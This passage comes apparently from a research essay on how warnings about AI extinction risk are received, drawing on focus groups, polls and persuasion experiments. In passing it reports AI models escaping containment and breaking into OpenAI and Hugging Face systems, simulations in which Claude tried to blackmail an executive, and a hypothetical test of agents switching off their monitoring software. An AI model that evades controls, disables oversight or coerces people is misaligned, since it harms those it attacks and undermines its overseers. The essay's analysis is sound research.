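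Hoes described the result cautiously in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones. Even if readers can worry about both, long-term risks could still displace present ones in newspapers, which have limited space, and in legislatures, which have limited time.

Campaigners who fear extinction might worry that talking about nearer harms will leave the larger danger unaddressed. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger over chatbots and teenage suicide will lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, all of which could also reduce catastrophic risks. They concede that lawmakers might stop at age limits for chatbots. In its 2026 focus groups, Engagious favored a script that started with current problems and ended with catastrophe.

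### One sitting with alarming articles

Longer warnings can change people's wider views of AI, at least briefly. In the "Doomsday" condition of *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 97 Americans with no background in computer science read seven or eight pages of excerpts from three articles. The first was an overview of catastrophic risks by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. The second was a *New York Times* article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google and warning of danger. The third was a report by the AI company Anthropic on simulations in which AI models acted against their employers. In one simulation, Anthropic's own model, Claude, tried to blackmail an executive.

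Participants answered questions before and after reading the articles. Their view of AI's effect on society became 0.40 points less favorable on a five-point scale, and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32. The researchers found very strong evidence for both changes and moderate evidence that views on whether AI would replace human workers did not change, so the articles did not make people more worried about everything.

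The researchers compared these readers only with their own earlier answers. The effect looks larger when they are compared with the 718 people who read neutral articles about AI. Readers of the four neutral packets became 0.05 to 0.13 points more favorable about AI's effect on society and 0.13 to 0.27 points more confident in safety testing, so the gap between alarming and neutral articles was about half a point on each question.

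The articles about catastrophe may have increased fear of losing control of AI, even though their readers agreed slightly less afterward, by 0.14 points, with statements that humans could lose control. Agreement fell more among readers of the neutral packets, by 0.29 to 0.75 points. The statements used after reading were different and harder to accept. One of the earlier statements was that people may rely too much on AI for important decisions, while one of the later ones was that people may be unable to turn advanced AI off. The researchers' own test of this outcome was inconclusive.

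The Doomsday condition can't show what kind of warning works best, because its articles combined test results, predictions of disaster and a famous scientist's regrets, and any of these could have changed readers' minds. The study also did not follow up with readers.

### Theme and moral content

The themes differ not only in moral content but also in how near, plausible and preventable the harm seems, so extinction's low scores do not show that audiences discount moral messages. Extinction was also not clearly the most moral theme. The theme of children, a strongly moral subject, was among the highest-scoring in the American test, but it should have scored low if audiences generally discounted moral messages.

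But moral content had no obvious relationship to score across the six themes, so the test does not show that it helps. Inequality is also a moral theme, and it scored poorly. Jobs scored highest, but a message about jobs can be about fairness or just about paying the rent.

Themes also differ in how much evidence the audience already has. A parent who has read about a teenager's suicide recalls that case when reading any message about chatbots, even one that cites no facts. Readers have no comparable case to recall for extinction, so the extinction message's low score could partly reflect missing evidence rather than the distance of the harm.

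### Separating frame from theme

Researchers can isolate the effect of a frame by keeping the subject the same. Social Change Lab has done this for protest rights, though not for AI. In *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest*, Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues (2026) gave about 3,500 British adults either one of five texts defending that right or an unrelated text. All five improved attitudes to protest rights. The texts that described protest as a basic right under threat, or its treatment as unjust, did not make people more willing to act than the unrelated text did. Only a text showing that protest works changed behavior. It raised by two percentage points the share of people who clicked through to a petition or a tool for contacting their member of parliament.

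For protest, moral frames improved opinions but did not lead to action. However, the "corporate power" text, about companies using the courts, improved attitudes most and also made people more willing to act. It may have worked partly by casting companies as wrongdoers, so the experiment does not cleanly separate moral frames from others.

The lab's plans for AI, set out in a funding proposal on Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, were to compare harms such as job losses, AI warfare, surveillance and existential risk. An experiment on the moral discount would need to combine the two approaches, varying both the harm and the frame. In this example, both test results are invented:

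| | Near harm | Distant harm |
|---|---|---|
| Moral frame | "It is wrong to sell children chatbots that tell them to keep secrets from their parents." | "It is wrong to build AI agents that people may one day be unable to switch off." |
| Evidence frame | "In a test, 12 of 40 chatbots told a child to keep secrets from her parents." | "In a test, 12 of 40 AI agents switched off the software that was monitoring them." |

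Every message would come from the same speaker. Participants would rate her credibility, their belief in the danger and their willingness to act, and could then sign a real petition. A control group would read an unrelated text, so that researchers could tell whether a message had little effect or backfired.

Suppose people rate a speaker's credibility out of 100. When she warns of the near harm, she scores 60 with the moral frame and 50 with the evidence frame. When she warns of the distant harm, she scores 40 and 30 respectively. Warning of the distant harm instead of the near one lowers her score by 20 points with either frame, and using the moral frame instead of the evidence frame raises it by 10 points for either harm. A test that varied only the harm would detect the 20-point drop but not the effect of the frame.

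Now suppose that her scores for the distant harm are 20 with the moral frame and 30 with the evidence frame. The moral frame then raises her score by 10 points for the near harm and lowers it by 10 for the distant one. Its average effect is zero, so researchers who looked only at the average would miss a real discount on moral warnings about extinction. Campaigners would most want to know about this pattern, but detecting it requires the largest sample. With four equal groups, researchers would need about 3,100 people for an 80% chance of detecting an overall difference between frames of a tenth of a standard deviation. They would need about 12,500 for the same chance of detecting an equally large difference between the frame's effects for near and distant harms, somewhat more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for all three of their experiments.

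The evidence for the two kinds of warning would also be hard to match. A test in which chatbots mislead a child shows the harm itself, but a test in which agents switch off monitoring software is only an indirect sign that people could lose control of more powerful AI. Researchers could ask a separate group to rate how convincing each finding is, then choose pairs with similar ratings.

Extinction differs from nearer harms in more than timing. To isolate the effect of timing, researchers could describe the same harm at two dates, for example AI agents shutting down hospital computers next year or in 20 years. They could also ask participants beforehand how likely they think each danger is. If people who consider extinction plausible respond to warnings of it as strongly as to warnings of nearer harms, campaigners' main problem is that the public doubts the danger, and changing a warning's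 moral tone would do little to solve it.

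## Warnings from AI executives, and an incident that replaced them

Campaigners can try to make an AI catastrophe seem plausible by citing people who ought to know about it or by describing something that has already gone wrong. Engagious tried both in the summer of 2026, in two rounds of dial-test focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to a script to show how they reacted to each part.

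In the first round, on July 28 and 29, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. They run SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all build advanced AI. Liberals found the argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

For the second round, on August 13 and 20, the researchers replaced the executives' warnings with a description of a real incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, AI models the company was testing for hacking ability got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into computer systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

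Engagious reports that this change had "a sizable persuasive effect". Many participants were horrified, and talk of catastrophe no longer struck them as fearmongering. Most had not heard of the incident until someone told them about it. The break-in was already public before the first round of focus groups, though its full extent was not. Hugging Face, the victim, had announced it on July 16 in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and OpenAI admitted its part five days later. Fatimah (2026) covered the admission the next day for the German broadcaster DW in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*.

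### Other differences between the rounds

The result is suggestive, but a focus group is a poor way to measure an effect. They are usually small, and Engagious gives neither the size of its groups nor any dial scores, so outsiders can't tell how large "sizable" is. Participants weren't randomly assigned to one script or the other. The rounds were also two to three weeks apart, and the people in the second may have been easier to persuade.

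The second version of the script also conceded that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with the argument that AI is dehumanizing. The old argument had done poorly because people who used AI did not think it was making *them* dumber, and the new one scored much better. The researchers had designed the script to win people over with present-day problems before it turned to catastrophe, so a better opening could have made participants more receptive to whatever came next.

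Removing the executives may also have helped. If conservatives disliked hearing that they should trust Altman or Amodei, a script with no executives and no incident might have beaten the first script too. The effects of the three names are hard to separate. Musk has a large conservative following and Amodei was in open conflict with the Trump administration, so the same listener could have trusted one and not the other. A proper experiment would randomly assign people to hear about the executives, the incident, both or neither. The version with both would be the most interesting because it would show whether an incident makes the executives' warnings easier to believe.

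In the second round, participants also brought up *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*, perhaps because the script had mentioned Hollywood. The incident was a break-in at a technology company, which is far less serious than extinction. Some participants may have drawn on plots they already knew to imagine how one could lead to the other, in which case the evidence only partly explains their response.

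The executives' failure matters less to campaigners because participants in the first round supported all six policies Engagious tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Some liberals doubted that anyone would enforce them properly. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Conservatives were warier of regulation in general than of these measures.

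Going by Engagious's descriptions, neither script used a moral argument to warn of catastrophe. The first relied on listeners trusting the judgment of three powerful men, while the second described an event they could judge for themselves. If the difference between the rounds is real, it shows that an evidence frame can work better than an appeal to authority, at least when many listeners doubt the authorities, but it doesn't show that an evidence frame works better than a moral one.

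### Whom Americans trust on AI

Polls confirm that AI executives are poor messengers for much of the public. For Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), Morning Consult polled 1,501 adults in late May on whom they trusted to make decisions about AI. Independent scientists came first, with 54% trusting them "a lot" or "some", compared with 47% for the general public, 41% for state governments and 36% for Congress. For chief executives of AI companies, the published figures are 13% who trust them "a lot" and 34% who trust them "not at all". These figures omit the answers in between, so the 13% is not directly comparable with the scientists' 54%.

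Asked whether they would rely more on their member of Congress or an AI company's chief executive to regulate AI, 34% of Americans chose Congress, 26% chose the executive, and 40% were unsure. Among the 18% who use AI several times a day, 44% chose the executive and 34% chose Congress.

These figures imply that only about 22% of everyone else chose the executive, and that Congress got about 34% in both groups. So heavy users don't seem to think less of Congress than other people do. They are about half as likely to be unsure, and nearly all of that difference goes to the executives. Using AI may have won them over, or people who already liked AI companies may use AI more.

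A campaigner might therefore do better quoting Altman to software engineers than at a town hall. But the poll asked about trust to make decisions, and a listener can believe a warning from someone he doesn't trust to make decisions. If the head of a chemical company said his factory might explode, his neighbors would probably take him seriously and also want somebody else to inspect it.

In a Politico poll of 2,064 American adults in September 2026, about half thought that AI executives sincerely believed their warnings that AI could destroy humanity. Another 26% thought the executives were trying to make their products look more powerful or important. These figures come from a report on the poll in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, concludes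 that the skeptics are "a loud minority".

That may be a little generous to the executives. The pollsters interviewed people from September 13 to 15, right after Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down and Altman and Musk agreed with him. The executives may have seemed more sincere that week than they did in July, when the first focus groups met. People could also think the executives were sincere without thinking they were right.

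A reputation for warning about AI does not seem to win much trust among younger Americans. *美國年輕人集體不信任 AI 巨頭 Alex Karp不信任率高達 81% 居首* (unwire.hk, 2026) reports on a CNBC and Generation Lab survey that asked 1,088 people aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine prominent figures in AI to handle the technology responsibly. A majority distrusted each of them. Amodei has written at length about the dangers of AI, and about 75% distrusted him, compared with about 70% for Altman and Musk and 65% for Microsoft's Satya Nadella. Many respondents probably knew little about some of these men, so differences of five or ten points may mean less than the high overall level of distrust.

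People also attribute selfish motives to the companies. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), large majorities thought AI companies' reasons for encouraging people to use AI included gaining power and replacing human workers. Smaller majorities thought the companies wanted to advance science and medicine or make everyday tasks simpler. Many respondents must have chosen both kinds of motive, which suggests they don't see the companies as purely selfish.

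### AI scientists compared with other scientists

The 54% who trust independent scientists might seem to settle who should deliver a warning. But people who study AI have a worse reputation than most scientists. The survey behind *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* used 13 questions about matters such as credibility, bias and benefit to society. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center and two other universities put them to national samples of between 1,500 and 1,750 US adults. A selection of the average ratings follows, on a scale from 1 to 5 where higher is more favorable:

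| | AI scientists (2025) | Scientists in general (2025) | Climate scientists (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthiness | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Sharing the respondent's values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoiding unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

Americans mostly accept that AI scientists are competent but are less sure they can be trusted. AI scientists scored lowest on unintended consequences in both 2024 and 2025, but they trail scientists in general by as much on shared values (0.52 points) and by more on trustworthiness (0.59). The gap on competence is 0.26.

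A speaker with this reputation gains little by listing her qualifications. She might do better to show whose side she is on, although the experiments with Dr. Spence suggest that this may not help her or may hurt her slightly. She could also rely on evidence that other people can check. Where she works probably matters too. The survey did not distinguish university researchers from company employees, and respondents who pictured company employees may have rated the companies as much as the science.

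Liberals and conservatives differ less in their opinions of AI scientists than in their opinions of other scientists. In 2025, liberals rated AI scientists only 0.28 points higher than conservatives did. The gap was 0.85 points for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists in 2023. Political ideology accounted for 2% of the variation in ratings of AI scientists, compared with 31% for climate scientists. Conservatives' general distrust of AI scientists is therefore too small to explain much of the split in the first focus groups. Conservatives may have objected to those three executives in particular, or to rich men telling them what to fear.

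Dror Walter, who led the survey, said in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* that AI had not become politicized in the United States, "at least not yet". President Trump took a step toward politicizing it in September 2026, when he called the claim that AI would take over the world a hoax. Landymore reports that in that month's Politico poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity. They differed more on whether to pause development, which 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters wanted, but both gaps are modest by American standards.

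### Fear as a sales pitch

Some prominent commentators agree with the 26% who see the warnings as marketing. Olson (2026), in *AI’s White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, argues that technology leaders have talked up the dangers of their own products since the start of the AI boom, first as a threat to civilization and lately as a threat to office jobs. "Fear, it turns out, is the ultimate sales pitch," she writes. On this view, a company that says its product could end the world is also implying that the product is extraordinarily powerful, and businesses afraid of falling behind will buy it.

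The Montreal AI Ethics Institute places the warnings in an older tradition of "fear, uncertainty and doubt". Gene Amdahl, a former IBM engineer, coined the phrase in the 1970s to denounce IBM's aggressive marketing, which he said scared customers away from other companies' machines. The comparison is inexact, because AI executives describe dangers in their own products.

Other critics think the warnings benefit Anthropic in other ways. The investor David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture". Sacks believes Anthropic uses fear to win strict rules that it can easily follow and smaller rivals cannot (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, says Anthropic marketed itself with a "veneer of safety" while concentrating on distant catastrophes and neglecting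 the harm its chatbot could already do.

Each accusation depends on a different reaction to the warnings. Olson's depends on customers concluding that the product is powerful, Sacks's on lawmakers becoming afraid, and Khlaaf's on customers thinking that Anthropic is safer than its competitors. A single warning could have all three effects, but evidence against one accusation may not weaken the others. Amodei replied to Sacks that the rules Anthropic supports often exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets. If that is right, it weakens the claim about regulatory capture, at least for small start-ups, but it doesn't address whether fear helps sell chatbots.

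Some critics make the opposite complaint. Gavin Baker, another technology investor, said in August 2026 that Amodei's warnings were turning the public against AI, feeding opposition to data centers and making it harder for AI companies to do business. If Baker is right, Amodei has a business reason to withhold his warnings. On the Bayesian account of interested speakers, audiences should then give the warnings more weight, whereas the first complaint implies they should give them less.

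Both complaints could be true, each of a different audience. In *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, Gioino (2026) argues that talk of risk reassures engineers, corporate customers and investors, who see it as diligence, but alarms the general public. She notes that by the 1930s airlines had unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights or maintenance work in advertisements, because these might make people think of a crash. Anthropic, by contrast, ran a television commercial that showed a burning house and rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether people could trust AI. Altman said he first took the commercial for satire.

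Gioino offers an analogy but no data on Anthropic's customers. Her advice also suits a company trying to sell tickets. An airline doesn't want people to think of crashes, but someone who sincerely wants the public to take a danger seriously has partly succeeded if the public becomes alarmed. Still, her account shows how a warning could profit one company while damaging its industry, and a listener who suspects this has reason to discount the warning somewhat.

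### Actions that cost something

Defenders of the executives point to things they have done at their own expense, arguing that a company that gives up money because of a danger is more likely to believe in it than one that only warns about it. Amodei made this case in October 2026 in reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. Amodei's examples, as related by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, include supporting a California safety law, delaying the release of the model Claude Mythos, refusing to sell to companies based in China and clashing with the US Department of War.

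Such actions are good evidence of sincerity only if a cynical company would have avoided them. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because its abilities had increased so much, and it is debatable whether a cynical company would have done the same. Amodei counts the delay as a sacrifice, but the Montreal AI Ethics Institute opens its discussion of fear as a marketing strategy with the same announcement. The company gave up sales for a time, but it also told the public that it had built something too powerful to release. Either sincere concern or marketing would explain the decision, so it should not change a listener's view of the company's sincerity much.

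The dispute with the government is harder to explain as salesmanship. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reports that the White House demanded that Anthropic remove some of the restrictions on models used by the military, and that the two sides were still in court over it in November. A company does not normally sue a large customer to impress it, though the dispute may have impressed other customers. Amodei admits that a critic could find an ulterior motive for every item on his list. thezvi thinks the actions were costly and not part of any scheme, but adds that other considerations forced the company to act in several cases.

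Calvin's own list included deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress that would override significant parts of state AI laws. Someone who reads only Amodei's list will probably think the company means what it says, and someone who reads only Calvin's will probably think it doesn't. Few listeners will see both lists, and fewer will know how to weigh a delayed product against a computing contract.

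The sacrifice is easier to see when an individual makes it. Early in September 2026, Jacob Coxon said he was resigning from Anthropic because AI companies were not acting responsibly. He had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). A wish to sell Anthropic's products can't explain a warning from someone who has just left the company, although a cynic might say he wanted attention.

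Coxon's post had more than 170 million views within days, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*. He framed the risk in moral terms, accusing the company of "gambling with our lives". This is as close as real events have come to showing that a moral warning about extinction can reach a huge audience. But Coxon was an insider who had given something up, and he posted two months after the Hugging Face incident. He thought people paid attention because recent cyberattacks had left them with a "latent understanding" of how serious things were. If so, the incident had prepared the public for his warning much as it prepared the focus groups in August.

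View counts don't measure belief, however, and many of those who shared the post may have done so to mock it.

### Warnings from before the companies existed

*Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, points out that researchers with no corporate incentives were warning of an AI catastrophe years before the AI companies existed. This suggests that the idea did not begin as a sales pitch. The website accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that predicts human extinction from AI. Yudkowsky and Soares say that before OpenAI was founded, they told Altman and Musk that starting it seemed foolish, and that they later advised Amodei against his push to build ever larger models.

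This refutes the claim that AI companies invented the danger, but it doesn't show why executives repeat the warning now. A company can use an idea that others sincerely hold to sell its products. How executives speak to different audiences offers a clue. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Olson notes that he spoke of existential risk again in 2023. But when he told Congress that year what concerned him about AI, he listed matters such as privacy and disinformation and left out extinction.

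The omission counts against regulatory capture as an explanation, because someone trying to frighten lawmakers into regulation would be unlikely to omit the most frightening item. It also casts some doubt on his candor. The most natural reading is that he adjusted his message to suit the audience, which is a reason to give less weight to any single statement of his, whether alarming or calm.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an executive's motives may affect how far people should trust the executive, but cannot make AI safe or dangerous. To assess the danger, they say, people should examine the arguments about how such machines would behave.

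This logic is hard to fault, but few listeners can follow the technical arguments, so most judge by the speaker's motives. Skeptics can also apply the argument from incentives to independent critics. Yudkowsky and Soares have no AI company to promote, but they have warned of extinction for so long that they resemble the committed speaker in the earlier example. An audience that dismisses executives because of their interests and campaigners because of their commitment may have only incidents and recently worried scientists left to rely on.

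An incident can raise the same suspicion if the only account comes from the company responsible. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and a cynic could take this as another boast about how capable its models are. But Hugging Face, which had no reason to advertise OpenAI's models, had reported an attack by autonomous AI agents before it knew whose they were. (It did recommend that companies keep an AI model on their own computers for emergencies, which could benefit Hugging Face because it distributes such models.) A listener therefore does not have to trust OpenAI to believe that the break-in happened, and this may be part of why it persuaded people whom the executives had not.

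### Distrust that goes back decades

Amodei has a different explanation for why warnings like his meet suspicion. In an August 2026 post, which Willison (2026) reproduces in part, he wrote that the public's negative view of AI was "fundamentally a crisis of trust" whose causes go back decades. He argued that ordinary people expect companies, governments and the technology industry to find some new way to take advantage of them, and that AI is only the latest example. He thought that actually curing cancer would help, but that a cheerful marketing campaign would not, because most people now find the promise that AI will cure cancer deceptive.

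Some evidence supports this theory, though it is also convenient for Amodei because it clears his own warnings of blame. When Engagious tested an optimistic script against its safety script, participants did not believe many of the optimistic script's claims about longer lives, abundant food and a booming economy. They seem to have doubted AI companies' promises at least as much as the first round's conservatives doubted the warnings. The distrust also extends to government, since two-thirds of Americans in the CBS News poll thought that government policy would not ensure that people use AI appropriately.

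None of this shows what caused the distrust. Researchers could test Baker's claim against Amodei's by randomly assigning people to read an executive's warning, an executive's promise or neither, then asking how they feel about AI and about the executive. The "Doomsday" articles described earlier made people think worse of AI's effect on society, which gives Baker some support, but that experiment did not isolate the effect of an executive's words.

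If Amodei is right, rewording an executive's warning would not help much. A moral frame would sound like public relations, and an evidence frame might sound like a company choosing which facts to release. The same words could be better received from someone people did not already distrust.

### "Not a safe AI company"

Even people who believe an executive's warning may use it against him. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic went public, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a short statement called the "MisAnthropic Statement". The National reports that the signers objected that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accused the company of undercutting its own safety pledges and lobbying for rules that served its interests, and concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

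Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* counts more than 1,000 signers, including winners of the Nobel Prize, the Turing Award and the Fields Medal. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, some signers want to slow AI development and others want to speed it up.

This accusation differs from the claim that the warnings are marketing. Olson thinks executives talk about the danger for money, which gives people a reason to doubt it. Many of the signers, by contrast, think the danger is real and criticize Anthropic for acting as if it were not, so the more accurate Amodei's warnings are, the stronger their criticism is. The physicist Max Tegmark, who signed, contrasted the company's public warnings of possible extinction with its pitch to prospective investors, which he says presents self-improving AI as a competitive advantage.

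The signers could point to specific conduct. In February 2026, Mint notes, Anthropic dropped its safety policy's commitment to pause development unilaterally if it lacked adequate safeguards. The organizers also allege that the company tried to weaken proposed AI laws in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National, but the general defense is well known. A company that expects others to build dangerous AI anyway may think it can do more good by leading the field than by trailing it. Calvin quotes the company as saying "you can't do safety from second place". The position is coherent and may be sincere, but a company that cared only about winning would say the same thing, so a doubtful listener cannot use the defense to judge whether Anthropic is sincere.

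The statement also combines both frames. "Reckless" and "in the name of the greater good" are moral language, but the abandoned commitment is on record, so a reader who dislikes the tone can still check whether Anthropic changed its policy. The climate researchers who lost credibility over their carbon footprints had a similar problem, because their audience could compare what they did with what they asked of others. No published study appears to have measured whether the statement, or the conduct it describes, made people less inclined to believe Anthropic's warnings. The share sale went ahead and raised more than $81 billion, but investors may care more about Anthropic's growth than its chief executive's consistency.

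An independent scientist would avoid most of these difficulties, but the independence of AI safety researchers is disputed. The Center for AI Safety claims that Anthropic's leaders built most of the field and are roughly its only funders, and that researchers hold back from criticizing the company for fear of losing money or jobs. This is a critic's account, and the center's own criticism shows that at least one safety organization does speak out. If the account is even partly right, a campaigner who introduces an AI safety researcher as independent should expect the audience to question who funds her.

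## Hearing the argument: the public, newcomers and AI researchers

In May 2023, three years before it attacked Anthropic, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive.

The sentence is a normative claim that includes no findings, accusations or explanation of how AI could kill everyone. Reactions to it therefore show what people think of a recommendation before hearing the argument for it.

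Most Americans agreed with the sentence. In early June 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities showed it to 2,407 adults and estimated that 59% of the public agreed and 26% disagreed. Kestin and Soares cite a YouGov poll of 1,001 voters the following month in which 70% agreed. But agreeing with a sentence requires no commitment, and Rethink Priorities also estimated that 68% of the public worried about AI in their daily lives only a little or not at all.

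### Why people disagreed with the 2023 statement

Rethink Priorities then asked a new group of Americans to explain their answers. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, two researchers sorted the comments of the 342 people who disagreed into categories, and a comment could fall into several.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% |
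| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it, for example because it is not sentient | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no body | 0.6% |

Rethink Priorities describes the objection that other problems come first as dominant, and it is the most common single answer, at 36%. However, the researchers split disputes about the facts into several categories, and the six that deny some part of the danger add up to 62%. Some people gave more than one of these reasons, so the share who gave at least one is lower than 62%, but it is probably still higher than 36%.

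Many comments about priorities also made factual claims. One person predicted that environmental change would make humans extinct "way way sooner" than AI could. In the published comments, no one suggested that extinction would be acceptable. So people who rejected this normative claim mostly did so because they disagreed with its factual assumptions.

Hardly anyone seems to have objected to the signers, but the survey was a poor way to detect distrust of signers such as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. None of the categories concerns the signers, and the closest published comment says that "these people" watch too many science fiction movies. However, the question, as Rethink Priorities prints it, gives the statement without the signers' names, though some respondents may have known from the news who had signed.

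The statement's wording also invited the most common objection. Someone who reads that AI belongs alongside nuclear war may reply that it is "not nuclear war bad" but still want strict rules for AI. Rethink Priorities acknowledges this, and warns that people may have made up their stated reasons afterward. Younger people were more likely than older people to say that other problems mattered more (43.3% compared with 27.8%), and often named climate change, which the statement leaves out.

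The comments about timing are probably the most dated. One person said they could not get Siri to take dictation reliably. Another recalled writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and pointed out that 39 years had passed. AI agents have since broken into a company's computers, so fewer people might give these reasons today.

### Ten short arguments

In 2024, Katja Grace and Nathan Young of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, tested whether giving reasons would help. They had collected short arguments in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. One is that competition can push well-meaning people into risky choices that nobody wants, and that AI will intensify important competitions. Such arguments rely on reasoning alone, so they fit neither the moral frame nor the evidence frame.

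AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports four polls of about 570 Americans in total, the largest of which had 500 participants. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power. They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was and gave a new estimate.

At first, a list of counterarguments followed each argument. Of the 40 people who saw such a list, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. People often lowered their estimate while saying that the argument was fairly compelling. In the largest poll, which left out the counterarguments, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

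The fall is better established than the rise, although far fewer people saw the counterarguments. If the texts had no effect, chance would produce a split as uneven as 21 to 7 about once in 80 tries, and one as uneven as the split in the largest poll about once in 15. But Grace and Young compared separate polls, which may have differed in other ways, rather than randomly assigning people to see counterarguments. They also call the project a "casual little survey" and did not check it carefully for errors.

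The counterarguments also came last, with no replies to them. One reader of the post suggested adding a reply to each, which would show whether people were responding to the objections themselves or to whatever they read last.

### Buttons, boxes and sliders

The way people entered their answers also affected the results. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button marked with a range, such as 5–25%. People who used buttons gave much lower estimates before reading anything. Young suggested that buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable, and Grace agreed.

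Sliders produced more changes in both directions, probably because people who had forgotten their first number could not easily select it again. Some of them would have seemed to change their minds when they had only set the slider imprecisely.

Buttons distort changes in a different way because each one covers a range of estimates. Someone whose estimate rises from 6% to 24% presses the 5–25% button both times and appears not to have moved, while a rise from 24% to 26% looks like a large change because it falls under a different button. To calculate averages, Grace and Young counted each button as roughly the geometric mean of its range, which is about 11% for the 5–25% button. The median first estimate across the survey was also 11%, so that figure may partly reflect how they labeled the buttons.

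Polls by Rethink Priorities suggest question format matters elsewhere too. When the group asked in words how likely AI was to cause extinction, an estimated 66% of the public thought it "not at all likely". When it later asked for a percentage chance by 2100, the median was 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. An average rise of 1.3 points is very small compared with differences like these.

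### The argument about music

Grace and Young introduced a control text as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the 11 texts, though it was the third worst at raising their estimates. Ratings of how compelling a message is may therefore be a poor measure of whether it changes anyone's mind. Some participants may also have paid little attention.

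The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. Its text gave 5% as an example of the chance of extinction that experts see, while participants' average first estimate was 24%, so for many of them believing the experts was a good reason to worry less. A commenter on the post suspected that people had moved their answers toward the 5% figure. The result seems to match the conservatives in the Engagious focus groups, who were unmoved by warnings from AI executives, but it may have a different cause.

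The most successful arguments were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people building catastrophic tools or events moving too fast. Arguments about AI as a new and hostile kind of agent were the next most successful. Only about 45 people read each text, so the order could easily change in another survey.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* recalled that none of the arguments gave a concrete example of an AI system misbehaving. Adding such an example to half of the texts would have tested the effect of evidence while holding the reasoning constant.

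### Longer essays

An older experiment had a better design but an unusual audience. In *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (Slate Star Codex, 2016), the blogger Scott Alexander asked about 3,000 of his readers to read one of five essays, assigned by the last digit of their birth date. Four essays argued that AI could be dangerous, and the fifth, a control, was about whether people live in a computer simulation.

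Readers' concern about AI risk rose by half a point on average on a ten-point scale. All the essays about AI did better than the control, but none clearly did better than the others. There is little evidence on how long persuasion about AI risk lasts, but in this case about two-thirds of the effect remained a month later.

Only about 2% of these readers had never heard of the debate, and most presumably liked Alexander's writing. A commenter wondered whether they had agreed with the essays out of politeness. Alexander had asked only half of them for their opinion before they read the essays, so that the other half would have no earlier answer to raise, and both halves gave similar answers afterward. This doesn't rule out politeness, because readers could overstate their agreement without having given an earlier answer.

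### An evening at Harvard

Kestin and Soares studied a live discussion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. About 180 people attended the event at Harvard on March 11, 2026. Soares spent 13 minutes arguing that sufficiently advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had gathered from colleagues and others. One was that language models may understand human goals better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

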